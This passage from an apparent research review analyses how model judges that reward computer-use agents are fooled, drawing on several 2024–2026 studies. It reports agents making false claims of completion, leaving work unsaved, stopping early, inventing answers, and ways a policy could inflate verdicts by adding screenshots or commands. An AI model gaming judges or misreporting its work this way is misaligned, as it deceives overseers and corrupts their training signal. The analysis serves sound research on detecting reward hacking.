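Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. Removing all the text reduced accuracy on web tasks by several times the average drop, as the last screenshots in these tasks often do not show what the agent typed earlier.

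Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, and that this is why confident claims of completion fool them. The ablations support this only in part. Text influenced verdicts more than the choice of screenshots did, but removing the text made the judges less accurate, so on balance it helped them. Most of the drop in accuracy came from removing the actions, which record what the agent tried to do and do not depend on its opinion of the result.

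Removing the agent's reasoning flipped 11.6% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Since verdicts have only two values, each flip either corrects a verdict or makes it wrong, so the removal must have corrected about 4.9% of verdicts and made about 6.7% wrong. Changing the screenshots, which barely affected accuracy, corrected roughly 3%. The agent's reasoning therefore seems to have misled the judges on some runs, though it helped them on more. The published averages do not show how many of the corrected verdicts were false successes.

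This test also does not isolate the agent's closing claim of success. Removing the reasoning can leave that claim in the record, because it can be part of an action. On the web, the agent ends a run with a stop action that contains its answer, and on Windows and Ubuntu it can issue an action called "done".

A direct test would change only the agent's claim. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes close, reporting that judges wrongly accepted many runs when the agent's reasoning was rewritten and the screenshots and actions were left unchanged. Judges are therefore vulnerable to misleading text, at least when a researcher writes it.

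It is less clear how much an agent's ordinary text misleads judges. *Agentic Reward Modeling* compared a judge that saw only screenshots with one that also saw the agent's text and actions. The added information lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3% on runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weak agent, but raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper attributes the drop to false statements in the weak agent's reasoning. That is plausible, but with 361 tasks, the drop amounts to about five runs and the increase to about four.

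Removing claims of success from the record would not be enough to protect a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that work through software commands instead of a screen. In one of its two environments, the agents write no closing message, yet judges still missed false successes. The judges tended to treat a longer, more complex series of commands as a sign of completion, whether or not any command had changed the data. A policy could therefore satisfy such a judge by issuing more commands without completing the task.

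Extra screenshots can have a similar effect. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 123 runs whose outcome a single screenshot could settle. They used CUAJudge, a judging method that reads many screenshots at once, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the model. They always included the decisive screenshot and added others from the same run. Precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, fell from 56% to 45%, so false acceptances rose from about 0.8 to about 1.2 for each correct one. Recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted, rose slightly.

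With extra real screenshots, the judge's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 68 to 61. A longer input alone could have caused the drop, so Wan and colleagues repeated the test with images of random noise that took up the same amount of input. With noise, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The content of the extra screenshots therefore caused the drop, and it made the judge more willing to accept runs.

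This result seems to conflict with OSReward, where the number of screenshots hardly mattered, but differences between the tests could explain why. OSReward's judges also read the full text history, the screenshots came from the end of the run, and many runs had no single decisive image. Wan and colleagues tested one small judge on runs selected so that one image was enough to judge each run. Their result shows that irrelevant screenshots can make a judge more lenient, but not that they usually do.

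If the effect is common, a policy could exploit it, because the policy decides how many steps to take. Opening a few more relevant-looking pages before stopping would add plausible screenshots to the record, but it would also use up steps and create more chances for a visible mistake. These tests don't show whether the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks during training.

### Results that the screen does not show

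Some runs look correct in every screenshot but fail the checker. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives three desktop examples. An agent types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving the file, edits an image but never exports the result to the file named in the task, or adds a browser bookmark that doesn't persist.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* describes one such run on Ubuntu, in which the task was to turn on Do Not Disturb. The agent opened the notification panel, where the switch was off, and clicked it. The panel disappeared, perhaps because it had timed out or the click had missed. The agent reported that Do Not Disturb was on. A second agent, with permission to operate the machine, reopened the panel and found the switch still off.

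If the agent never saved the spreadsheet, a careful judge can notice that the action history contains no save command. In the Do Not Disturb run, however, the history contains the required click, which would also be there if the setting had changed. A judge limited to the record cannot tell whether the setting changed unless the agent reopens the panel and leaves a screenshot of the switch.

A policy can learn to omit the save step because it can make that choice in every run. It has less control over whether a particular click registers, but it can choose whether to check afterwards. If the judge accepts the Do Not Disturb run without that check, reopening the panel can't increase the reward and could lose it.

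A judge can also reject a successful run because evidence is missing. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* attributes some wrong rejections to invisible state changes and to runs that never visibly confirm an irreversible action, such as deleting or posting something. A judge that rejected all such runs would reward agents for displaying their results, and would withhold the reward from agents that did the task correctly but had no page that showed it.

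People are also limited when they have only the recording. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 278 runs on which their own judging system's verdicts were uncertain. An independent expert, who saw the same instructions, screenshots and actions as the judges, agreed with the final labels on 80.9% of the runs. The expert's F1 was 82.2, compared with 77.9 for the best model judge, a Codex agent running GPT-5.5. On runs like these, a more capable judge can remove only some of the remaining errors unless it gets more evidence.

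### Repeating and combining verdicts

Rerunning the same judge several times and averaging its verdicts may leave most of its errors in place. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on identical input with random sampling, 6–9% of verdicts changed. At that rate, a judge that is wrong on 20% of runs would repeat more than half of its mistakes on a rerun, even if every changed verdict had been a mistake. The repeated mistakes may be systematic errors in Egashira and colleagues' sense, which averaging does not remove.

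Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. The top judges in OSReward agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges from the same developer agreed only slightly more than judges from different ones (0.731 against 0.709). A majority vote of three top judges was about one point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost.

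On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the pool contains useful information that voting misses. But a pool of two judges, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would contain the correct verdict every time, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

More reasoning helped weak judges most, raising accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. A policy that learns to satisfy one of these judges may also satisfy others, including one that a developer adds to check for reward hacking.

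### Exposure before training

The agents in these recordings had not trained against the judges that scored them, so the judges' rewards had not made any kind of failure more frequent. The tests therefore measure how vulnerable a training run would be to reward hacking, but cannot detect reward hacking itself.

Sumyk and Kosovan's warning that error rates may shift during training applies to these figures too. If a policy trained on the verdicts of Qwen3-VL-8B learned to produce more of the failures that the judge accepts, the 40.1% false-positive rate from OSReward would understate the judge's rate on that policy's runs. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to score a policy's runs throughout training with something other than the judge that rewards them.

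## Training runs scored by a second evaluator

Two projects from 2026 compared a policy's reward with a second measure of its success. Yang and colleagues trained a web agent under three different judges and tested the resulting policies on new tasks. Wan and colleagues had both the judge and a checker evaluate every training run.

### One web agent under three judges

Yang and colleagues trained an agent with 4 billion parameters. It first imitated 412 demonstrations, then practised on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. Its usual judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To avoid the cost of that model, they also built an 8-billion-parameter judge by distillation, training the smaller model on 12,500 runs to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts. The third judge was Qwen3-VL-8B without this extra training. The same model accepted 40.1% of failed runs in the test by Sun and colleagues.

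With the distilled judge, training reward and success on new tasks changed in nearly the same way as with GPT-4.1. With the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, training reward was higher but success was substantially lower, which Yang and colleagues call "clear reward hacking behavior". They measured success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, and excluded tasks interrupted by a blocked page or lost connection.

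For the two better judges they also report official scores on three benchmarks, in percent:

| Policy | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| Trained under GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Trained under the distilled judge | 68.9 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |

The averages are almost equal because the policy trained under the distilled judge scores about five points lower on WebVoyager and about five points higher on DeepShop, which has only 150 tasks.

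Models also did all of this evaluation. GPT-4o scored WebVoyager and DeepShop, o4-mini scored Online-Mind2Web, and GPT-4.1 scored the comparison of the three judges during training. In that comparison, GPT-4.1 was therefore scoring one policy trained on its own verdicts and another trained under the distilled judge, which imitates it. If either policy had learned a trick that GPT-4.1 accepts, the evaluation would have counted the trick as success. The official scores reduce this risk somewhat because they come from other models, but all three evaluators are OpenAI models and may make some of the same mistakes.

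This problem doesn't affect the Qwen3-VL-8B result in the same way, because GPT-4.1 had no part in that policy's reward. However, that result shows two models disagreeing, and no checker or person determined which was right.

The distilled judge's accuracy has a similar limitation. On 500 runs from different stages of training, it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8%, with an F1 of 92.1%. These figures imply about 51 disagreements and about 150 runs that both models rejected. Even if the distilled judge had accepted the run in every disagreement, it would have accepted only about a quarter of the runs that GPT-4.1 rejected. It did worse on AgentRewardBench, a set of web runs with human labels, where 27% of the runs it accepted were failures. Yang and colleagues consider this estimate pessimistic because those runs came from other agents and lacked most of the browser feedback that the judge normally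 reads.

### Other causes of high reward and low success

Part of the Qwen3-VL-8B result would be expected even without reward hacking. A lenient judge gives the same policy higher rewards from the start of training, so higher training reward alone is weak evidence of reward hacking. The judge's errors could also have slowed learning, since D would be about 0.6 at the error rates Sun and colleagues measured for that judge.

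Training reward and test success can also diverge when the judge stays the same. Yang and colleagues varied how many times the algorithm reused each batch of runs before collecting new ones. With three passes over each batch instead of two, training reward stayed high, but success on Online-Mind2Web peaked early and then declined. They attribute the decline to excessive reuse, which trains the policy on runs that its current version would no longer produce. Because the training and test tasks differed, the policy may also have learned behavior that worked only on the training tasks.

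Neither problem explains why only one of the three judges produced a large shortfall. The policies trained under GPT-4.1 and its imitation had the same gap between training and test tasks, yet their success kept pace with their reward. The choice of judge is therefore the likely cause. It is harder to tell whether Qwen3-VL-8B misled the policy or only slowed its learning, because reward was measured on one set of tasks and success on another.

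Yang and colleagues don't describe the policy's behaviour, though a description would help. They sorted 100 failed runs from several versions of their agent and attributed 51% to access problems such as blocked pages, and 27% to poor reasoning or forgotten constraints. The sample included only recognised failures, so it would miss runs that the evaluator wrongly accepted, however common they were.

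### Shorter runs can be better runs

In the main training run, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average number of steps on Online-Mind2Web fell from 14.0 to 8.9 over 80 iterations. Such a drop can suggest reward hacking, because judges often accept incomplete work, but success on the same benchmark, as scored by o4-mini, rose from 47.0% before reinforcement learning to 67.0% at the end.

A policy that wastes fewer steps on failed clicks and detours will produce shorter runs. The step limit, which was 15 during the first part of training, also encouraged shorter runs, since finishing sooner helped whether the policy had found a better route or had given up on the last part of the task. The amount done in a step also varies, since the agent can click a search box, type a query and press Enter in one step.

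Yang and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases typical of certain habits and found that steps in which it diagnosed an obstacle, such as a security check, rose from 14.2% to 23.7% of all steps. The agent also more often went through the task's conditions and stated that each one was met. The judge never saw this reasoning, so although the added text could look like an attempt at persuasion, it could not have affected the verdict directly. It may still have influenced the final answer, which the judge did see.

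Researchers would learn more from run length if they measured it separately for runs that the judge accepts but a second evaluator rejects. If those runs became shorter and more common while other runs stayed the same length, early stopping would be a good explanation.

### A judge and a checker on every run

Wan and colleagues recorded the two verdicts needed for such an analysis. They trained separate policies on OSWorld tasks for the Chrome browser (23 training tasks), the presentation program Impress (24) and the operating system itself (12). Each area had about as many test tasks as training tasks. Each policy trained with GRPO for 75 steps of 64 runs, a total of 4,800 runs, or about 400 attempts at each operating-system task.

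They compared four sources of reward. One was OSWorld's own checkers, and the other three were judges built from vision-language models.

CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once and returns a yes or no. Wan and colleagues do not say which model it used in these training runs.

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides judging among four model roles. A selector lists the intermediate results that the task requires, and a verifier checks each one against the screenshots before and after the relevant action. A reviewer then looks for missing requirements or weak evidence and can send the list back for another check. A final judge reads the whole exchange and returns a yes or no. Li and colleagues made the reviewer strict to reduce false positives. On 1,409 recorded runs, adding the reviewer raised the judge's precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered its recall from 88.4% to 82.3%.

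SeekJudge, which Wan and colleagues designed, also has four roles, all performed by one model with 9 billion parameters. Two of them turn the run into a text timeline by noting what each action hit and how the screen changed. The third reads the timeline and can send questions about individual screenshots to the fourth, which answers them one image at a time, for up to eight rounds. The judge then scores the run from 0 to 100 on several scales, such as how much of the task is complete and how reliable the evidence of success is. It also assigns every step to one of nine classes.

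For training, a small statistical model that the paper calls the RL calibrator combines five of those scores into one score for the run, S. The reward for a run of N steps is

$$R = S + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k$$

where s_k depends on the class of step k. A step that completes part of the task gets +0.15. A false claim of completion gets −0.15 if no earlier wrong action caused the failure. Because the formula averages over steps, that penalty reduces the reward of a ten-step run by only 0.03. GRPO can magnify small differences when the runs in a group have similar scores, but most of the protection against false claims has to come from S.

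Before training, Wan and colleagues fitted the calibrator on about 1,000 runs by the untrained policy, using the checkers' verdicts as labels, and then froze it. The runs came from the same three areas as the training tasks. CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no comparable adjustment.

### The unconfirmed gain

J is the percentage of training runs that pass under the judge, and G is the percentage of the same runs that pass under the checker. The unconfirmed gain is the rise in J minus the rise in G over training. The table gives the results for policies based on Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three areas. Changes and gaps are in percentage points. The last column gives the success rate, according to the checkers, on test tasks that the policy never trained on.

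| Reward | Change in J | Change in G | Unconfirmed gain | J − G at start | J − G at end | Test success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6 |

CUAJudge reported the largest improvement of the four, but the checkers confirmed only about a sixth of it. They confirmed roughly two thirds of the improvement for SeekJudge and for OS-Themis.

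Wan and colleagues report that the checker's smoothed pass rate on the training tasks was 45.5% for the CUAJudge policies. If this is the value at the end of training, subtracting the gain during training gives a starting rate of about 40%. The same calculation gives 38% to 40% for the other three rewards, which is consistent with all the policies starting from the same model. On this reading, CUAJudge's pass rate rose from about 33% to 63%, while the checker's rose from about 40% to 45.5%.

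Fixed error rates cannot produce this pattern. In the earlier fixed-rate model, J = e₋ + DG, with rates as percentages, so any change in J is D times the change in G. Since D is at most 1, J cannot rise faster than G. CUAJudge's results would require a D of about 6, so its error rates on the policy's runs must have changed during training.

### What the gap contains

A run can add to the gap between J and G only if the two verdicts differ. If the judge accepts a run that the checker rejects, the run counts towards J but not G. If the judge rejects a run that the checker accepts, it counts towards G but not J. All other runs count equally towards both or towards neither. It follows that

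$$J - G = A - B$$

where A is the percentage of runs accepted against the checker and B is the percentage rejected against it.

At the end of training, CUAJudge's pass rate was 17.7 percentage points higher than the checker's, so at least 17.7% of all runs passed CUAJudge but failed the checker. If CUAJudge's pass rate was then about 63%, at least 28% of the runs it rewarded were false successes by the checker's standard. The actual share would be higher if CUAJudge was still rejecting some runs that the checker passed.

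The 25-point change is less easy to interpret, because A may have risen, B may have fallen, or both. These three invented cases all fit the published gaps to within rounding:

| Case | A, start to end (%) | B, start to end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only false successes increase | 5.0 to 30.1 | 12.4 to 12.4 |
| Both change | 5.0 to 17.7 | 12.4 to 0 |
| Only wrong rejections decrease | 17.7 to 17.7 | 25.1 to 0 |

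In the last case, the policy would have learned to make its successes easier to recognise, for example by leaving the finished result on the screen, without making its failures more convincing. This is arithmetically possible but unlikely, because CUAJudge would have to start by rejecting 62% of successful runs and accepting 30% of failed ones (a D of only 0.08), and then stop rejecting successes altogether.

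Recorded runs give a more realistic starting point. On Wan and colleagues' benchmark of 278 uncertain runs, CUAJudge rejected 38% to 39% of the successful runs, depending on the model behind it. At that rate, B would have been about 16% at the start of training and A about 8%. A would then have had to more than double by the end, even if wrong rejections disappeared. The estimate is rough because the benchmark runs came from other tasks, but it makes an increase in false successes the most likely source of much of the gap.

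The formula also needs care when J − G is negative, as it was throughout training for OS-Themis. The final value was −13.9 points, so runs that the judge rejected but the checker passed made up at least 13.9% of all runs. The judge may also have accepted runs that the checker failed. If the first group was 20% of all runs, the second was about 6%. Publishing A and B separately would remove this ambiguity, and anyone with both verdicts for each run can count them.

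SeekJudge uses a graded score as its reward, but J counts only passes. The policy can therefore earn more reward without changing J, by raising the score of a run that already passes or of one that still fails. SeekJudge's unconfirmed gain of 4.2 points may exclude some of what the policy learned from the judge.

### Whether the judge's reward caused the change

A policy can produce more convincing failures simply by becoming more competent, so A can rise even if the judge's errors never influenced the policy. In the CUAJudge runs, however, the pass rate measured by the checker rose by only five points, which is probably too small an improvement to explain why so many more failures looked finished.

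The best control would be to apply CUAJudge to the runs of the policy trained on checker rewards. That policy improved more, so if competence caused the rise in CUAJudge's wrong acceptances, they should have risen there too. If they rose only when CUAJudge supplied the reward, the reward would be the likely cause. Wan and colleagues scored each policy only with the checker and the judge that trained it. Other groups could run the control for at least SeekJudge, because its public release, ZJUSCL's *SeekJudge 9B*, includes the weights and links to code for hosting the model as a reward server.

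Checker errors could also contribute to the gap. People who reviewed 71 disagreements between checkers and a different judge sided with the judge in 48. If a policy learned to do a task correctly but the task's checker always rejected the result, J would rise and G would not, so a real improvement would look like a false success.

Such errors matter because there are few tasks. Each of the 12 operating-system tasks accounts for about 8% of the runs in that area, and so for nearly 3 points of the three-area average. A single faulty checker could therefore produce the whole unconfirmed gain for OS-Themis or most of SeekJudge's, but not CUAJudge's 25 points. To produce a gain that large, faulty checkers would have to affect about a quarter of the training runs, and the policy would have to learn the correct solutions to those tasks during training.

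SeekJudge's small gap is partly due to its calibrator, which learned from the same checkers that supplied G, so some agreement between the two is expected. CUAJudge might also have had a smaller gap if it had been calibrated in a similar way. To test how much the calibrator matters, Wan and colleagues replaced it with a version fitted on separate benchmarks. With another policy model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, test success on Impress was 38.8% with the original calibrator and 36.5% with the replacement, compared with 30.4% for checker rewards. SeekJudge can therefore be a useful reward without labels from the training environment, at least on Impress. However, Wan and colleagues report only success rates for this test, not the unconfirmed gain with the replacement.

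The published figures are also smoothed, with each step's value contributing 5% to a running average. If a pass rate rises steadily for 75 steps and the average starts at the first value, the smoothed curve rises only about three quarters as far. The actual gap for CUAJudge at the last step could therefore have been wider than 17.7 points. Training success typically varied by about 2.2 points between repeated runs, so there is little reason to treat the difference between the small gaps of 2.9 and 4.2 points as real.

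### Success on new tasks

OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed gain of the three judges. It recorded a rise of 7.9 points, and the checkers confirmed 5.0. The improvement it reported was therefore mostly genuine, but small. Its policies succeeded on only 25.6% of the test tasks, about the same as CUAJudge's 25.1%.

The judge's strictness may be responsible. If the checker's pass rate was about 43% at the end, the judge was still rejecting at least a third of the successful runs. On a task that the policy rarely solves, a rejected success can leave a group with no positive reward, and GRPO then learns nothing from that group. A judge that rejected every run would have an unconfirmed gain of zero or less, but the policy would learn nothing from its scores.

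The policies trained on SeekJudge and on the checkers did better, with test success of 31.6% and 30.2%. Based on the repeated runs, the difference between two of these three-area averages has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the gap between SeekJudge and the checkers could be due to chance. Both policies beat the one trained on CUAJudge by at least three standard errors. Each score is an average over five tests during training, so it reflects how quickly a policy learned as well as how well it performed at the end.

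SeekJudge's graded reward can still favour the best run in a group that CUAJudge or OS-Themis would reject entirely. This extra information is unrelated to false successes and could account for some of SeekJudge's lead in test success.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B's test success, averaged over the three areas, was 28.0% with SeekJudge, 24.5% with CUAJudge, 22.9% with the checkers and 22.5% with OS-Themis. CUAJudge did no worse than the checkers here. Wan and colleagues report J and G only for Qwen3-VL-8B, so it is unclear whether UI-TARS found fewer ways to exploit CUAJudge or learned enough real skill to compensate. Either way, a large unconfirmed gain with one policy does not show that the same judge would fail with another.

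Checkers also need a second evaluator when their verdicts are used as the training reward. The same program then supplies both J and G, so the unconfirmed gain is zero by definition. Checker rewards raised G on the training tasks by 16.0 points, compared with 9.5 for SeekJudge, but this advantage did not carry over to the test tasks. The policies may have overfitted to particular training tasks or learned to satisfy particular checkers, and J and G do not show which.

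OS-Themis has performed better elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained phone agents on its verdicts and tested them on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with hand-written success rules. The success rate of a Qwen3-VL-8B policy rose from 47.6% to 54.7%. Training with a simpler judge, which used the same large model but looked at only the last two screens, raised it to 51.7%. In a larger trial with 1,024 training tasks, a 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 45.3% to 55.6%. These scores show that training on the verdicts made the agents better at completing tasks, though whether false successes became more common during training cannot be determined from final scores alone. Li and colleagues warn of "semantic reward hacking", in which a policy finds screens or actions that exploit gaps in the judge's reasoning, and recommend human validation before deployment.

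All of these experiments are fairly short. 75 steps are too few to show whether SeekJudge's gap would level off or keep widening. Hu and colleagues describe keeping a judge reliable under sustained optimization as an open problem.

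## Developers' reports of what agents learned to do

Yang and colleagues do not describe what the agent did on the screen in the run that they call reward hacking, and J and G do not show it. Other developers describe their agents' behaviour, and some of it looks like reward hacking. However, the best-described cases come from agents that had not yet trained on a judge's verdicts. False claims became rarer after such training in the one project that counted them before and after.

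That project is *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator* (PAE) (2024), in which one model invents web tasks, an agent attempts them, and a judge decides which attempts the agent should imitate. In *MobileGUI-RL*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents, and in *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents for desktop programs. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger agent, with 230 billion parameters. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on tasks from a pool of nearly 300,000.

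| System | Judge | What the judge reads | Evidence of judge-pleasing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAE | Claude 3 Sonnet or a Qwen2-VL model | Last three screenshots, final answer | Made-up answers, counted before and after training |
| MobileGUI-RL | A large model such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Last few screenshots | One unfinished run from before training; early exits mentioned without data |
| SEAgent | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | Every screenshot and action | A concern of the designers |
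| UI-TARS-2 | UI-TARS-2 itself | All text, last five screenshots | Wrong acceptances on test runs; no clear hacking in inspected rewards |
| WebGym | GPT-4o | Selected screenshots, a checklist, final answer | One wrongly accepted run |

### Screens that look finished

Shi and colleagues show a phone run in which the agent had to create a calendar event for the next day at 20:00, with a title, a description and a length of 30 minutes. The agent omitted the description and didn't set the end time. This agent had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and the trained version completed both steps. The paper does not give the judge's verdict on the first run, so it is unclear whether the incomplete run would have earned a reward. The judge received the last screenshots but no action history, so it could have detected the missing description only if one of those screenshots showed the event's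 details.

Bai and colleagues write that long runs by web agents often end at pages that look like the right one, or with answers that seem correct until someone checks them against the evidence. They give this as a reason for their judge's design but do not count how many runs end this way.

SEAgent considers a judge more reliable when it reads the entire run than when it relies on the final screen. It therefore trains a judge to read the whole run and label each action as correct or as a mistake or needless repetition. The policy learns to repeat the correct actions and avoid the others. The agent's success rate on five OSWorld programs rose from 11.3% to 34.5%, which shows that the complete method worked, but not that a judge of final screens would have taught the agent to make unfinished tasks look finished.

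*GSAR* (2026), a phone-agent project, describes flawed verdicts as noise that impairs learning. It bases the reward on interface elements that appear when a task has succeeded. This could make verdicts more accurate, but if the same elements can appear before the task is complete, a policy could learn to stop at that point.

The clearest examples of unsaved changes, such as the spreadsheet that an agent closed without saving, still come from the tests on recorded runs. The agents in those tests had not trained under the judges that scored them.

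### Success claimed in the answer

An agent can also leave the wrong screen open and claim success in its answer. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* describes an agent that says it has found a product while it is still on Google's home page. Another agent reaches the right page but gives a wrong answer. The paper calls both errors visual hallucinations. In its analysis of errors by a 7-billion-parameter agent, these hallucinations accounted for 37% before reinforcement learning and 23% afterwards.

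It is not clear whether these figures are shares of the failed runs or of all runs, but made-up answers became rarer in either case. If the figures are shares of the failed runs, made-up answers fell from about 31% of all runs to about 18%, since the agent failed 85.1% of the tasks before training and 77.7% afterwards.

The paper traces the habit to the earlier imitation stage, where the small agent learned to write answers that resembled those in Claude 3 Sonnet's demonstrations without recognising whether they were correct. In the next stage, the agent imitated only the runs that the judge accepted. This method makes a habit rarer if the judge accepts it less often than the agent's other behaviour, so the judge probably rejected many of the made-up answers.

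Human annotators disagreed with the judge on 8.6% of runs. On a set of simplified WebArena tasks with checkers, training raised success from 18.0% to 24.6%. Success reached 23.1% when Qwen2-VL-7B both invented the tasks and judged the runs. Training therefore produced a real improvement even with a weak judge, although some false successes may have remained.

Bai and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which the agent had to find out which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why. It listed the groups correctly but gave only general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. A judge that had only the task description accepted the run and stated that the screenshots supported those reasons. A judge with a checklist rejected the run because the task asked for a reason for each group and it found no explicit reasons in the screenshots. The human evaluator also rejected it.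 The paper does not link this single false success to a change during training.

Bai and colleagues used the checklist judge for training. It first checks whether the screenshots confirm each required fact, then whether they support every claim in the agent's answer. Its prompt includes a warning that there is a "high chance" that the agent will make up an answer. The developers therefore expected made-up answers, perhaps from experience, but the warning does not show how often they occurred. On 80 runs with human labels, the checklist raised precision for all three judge models they tested. GPT-4o's recall fell, however, meaning that it rejected more successful runs.

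The agent in MobileGUI-RL ends a run by declaring success or failure, but its judge receives only the instruction and the screenshots. The declaration therefore can't influence the judge, and the policy has to change what is on the screen to win approval.

### Runs that end early

Shi and colleagues write that agents with sparse rewards often learn to "give up" on difficult or ambiguous tasks and end the run before properly attempting them. They publish no run of this kind and no count, so their statement is weak evidence about their own agent. To discourage the behaviour, they changed the reward. If a run τ lasts |τ| steps and the limit is T_max, it earns

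$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{base}} \cdot \text{clip}(e^{-\lambda|\tau|}, \alpha_{\min}, \alpha_{\max}) & \text{if the judge accepts} \\ -\beta_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{|\tau|}{T_{\max}}\right) & \text{if the judge rejects} \end{cases}$$

The second line penalizes rejected runs for exiting early, and the penalty shrinks linearly as the run gets longer. With a limit of 25 steps, a rejected run loses 0.8β_max if it stops after 5 steps, 0.2β_max after 20, and nothing if it uses all 25. The first line gives shorter accepted runs a larger reward, within the bounds α_min and α_max.

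Giving up and stopping early at a screen the judge accepts may produce runs of the same length, but they earn different rewards. The judge normally rejects a run in which the agent gives up. Under a plain 0/1 reward, that run earns the same zero as one that fails after using every step, so the agent has no incentive to keep trying unless it sometimes succeeds. An early stop that the judge accepts earns a full reward, so training makes it more common. The penalty discourages giving up but does not apply to accepted early stops, which even earn a bonus for being short.

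An invented example shows how these two parts of the formula interact. Suppose r_base is 1, λ is 0.05, β_max is 0.5, the limit is 25 steps, and the bounds have no effect. Honest attempts take 15 steps and the judge accepts 34% of them, as in the earlier mail example. A trick takes 5 steps and never completes the task. The table shows how often the judge must accept the trick for its average reward to match that of honest attempts.

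| Reward | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.34 |
| Penalty for early rejected runs only | 0.43 |
| Bonus for short accepted runs only | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.36 |

With these numbers, the bonus cancels most of the protection that the penalty provides. Other settings would change the balance.

Shi and colleagues also write that they discard groups in which every run fails. The penalty would therefore have no effect on tasks the policy never solves, which are the tasks where an agent seems most likely to give up.

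When the developers replaced the whole formula with a 0/1 reward, success on AndroidWorld fell from 30.0% to 23.5% for the smaller agent and from 44.8% to 35.5% for the larger one. Checkers score AndroidWorld, so the formula improved real performance. But the comparison removed the penalty and the bonus together, so it does not show which one helped. It also does not show whether the agents had been giving up.

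The developers of UI-TARS-2 used length penalties in some settings to discourage both premature endings and runs that never stop. On general web tasks, where the model judge supplied the reward, runs became shorter as rewards rose. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* attributes this to less unnecessary exploration. The trained agent's OSWorld score supports that explanation because it kept rising when the developers allowed more steps, and an agent that had learned to stop early everywhere would have gained little from the extra steps. The agent could still have learned to stop early on the web tasks, where it trained under the judge.

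A tighter step limit can have a similarly ambiguous effect. When Bai and colleagues cut the limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 steps to 10, 20 and 30, success on new websites rose from 38.2% to 42.9%. They suggest that the shorter limit made the agent learn more from its early decisions and less from late recoveries. The shorter limit also gave the agent more reason to answer before it had finished checking. They appear to have scored the test with the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so some of the gain could come from premature answers that the judge accepted. Human labels for runs under both limits would show whether it did.

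### How UI-TARS-2 learned from a lenient judge

UI-TARS-2 judged its own runs on general web tasks after extra training for that role. It reached an F1 of 83.8 on 300 human-labeled runs. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes the judge's false-positive rate as relatively high but doesn't give a figure.

The F1 score could reflect very different false-positive rates. If about 72% of the 300 runs had succeeded, a judge that accepted every run would have had roughly the same F1 score. If half had succeeded and the judge recognised 95% of the successes, it would have accepted about 32% of the failures.

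Training nevertheless raised the agent's success rate, as scored by checkers, from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. These gains cannot all be due to the judge, because the final agent combines several separately trained models, some of which were trained on games with exact scores or on questions with known answers.

The developers inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking. They suggest that success in a GUI task is more concrete than quality in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument, citing evidence such as a web address or a confirmed database transaction. A judge that reads screenshots can use this evidence only when it appears on the screen.

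The developers also believe that when the judge wrongly accepts a failed run, the benefit outweighs the harm. Such a run can contain many correct steps, which earn a reward along with the mistakes.

This is plausible, but it explains only part of what a policy has to learn. In the mail task, suppose the policy initially reaches the settings page and flips the switch in 40% of runs, and clicks Save in half of those. The judge accepts every run that flips the switch, whether or not it saves the setting. Training therefore rewards the steps that lead to the switch, and the policy learns to flip it in 90% of runs. If it still clicks Save in half of those, the real success rate rises from 20% to 45%.

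False successes also rise from 20% to 45% of runs, an unconfirmed gain of 25 points. Once the switch is on, the agent earns the same reward whether it clicks Save or stops there, so completing the earlier steps correctly gives it no reason to click Save.

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator(PAE)* describes a variant in which Claude 3 Sonnet judged each step separately and the agent imitated every approved step. The judge was too generous, and the agent ended up worse than before reinforcement learning, so rewarding steps that only look correct can do more harm than good. This result does not rule out the explanation for UI-TARS-2, because that model's judge scored whole runs and had extra training for the task.

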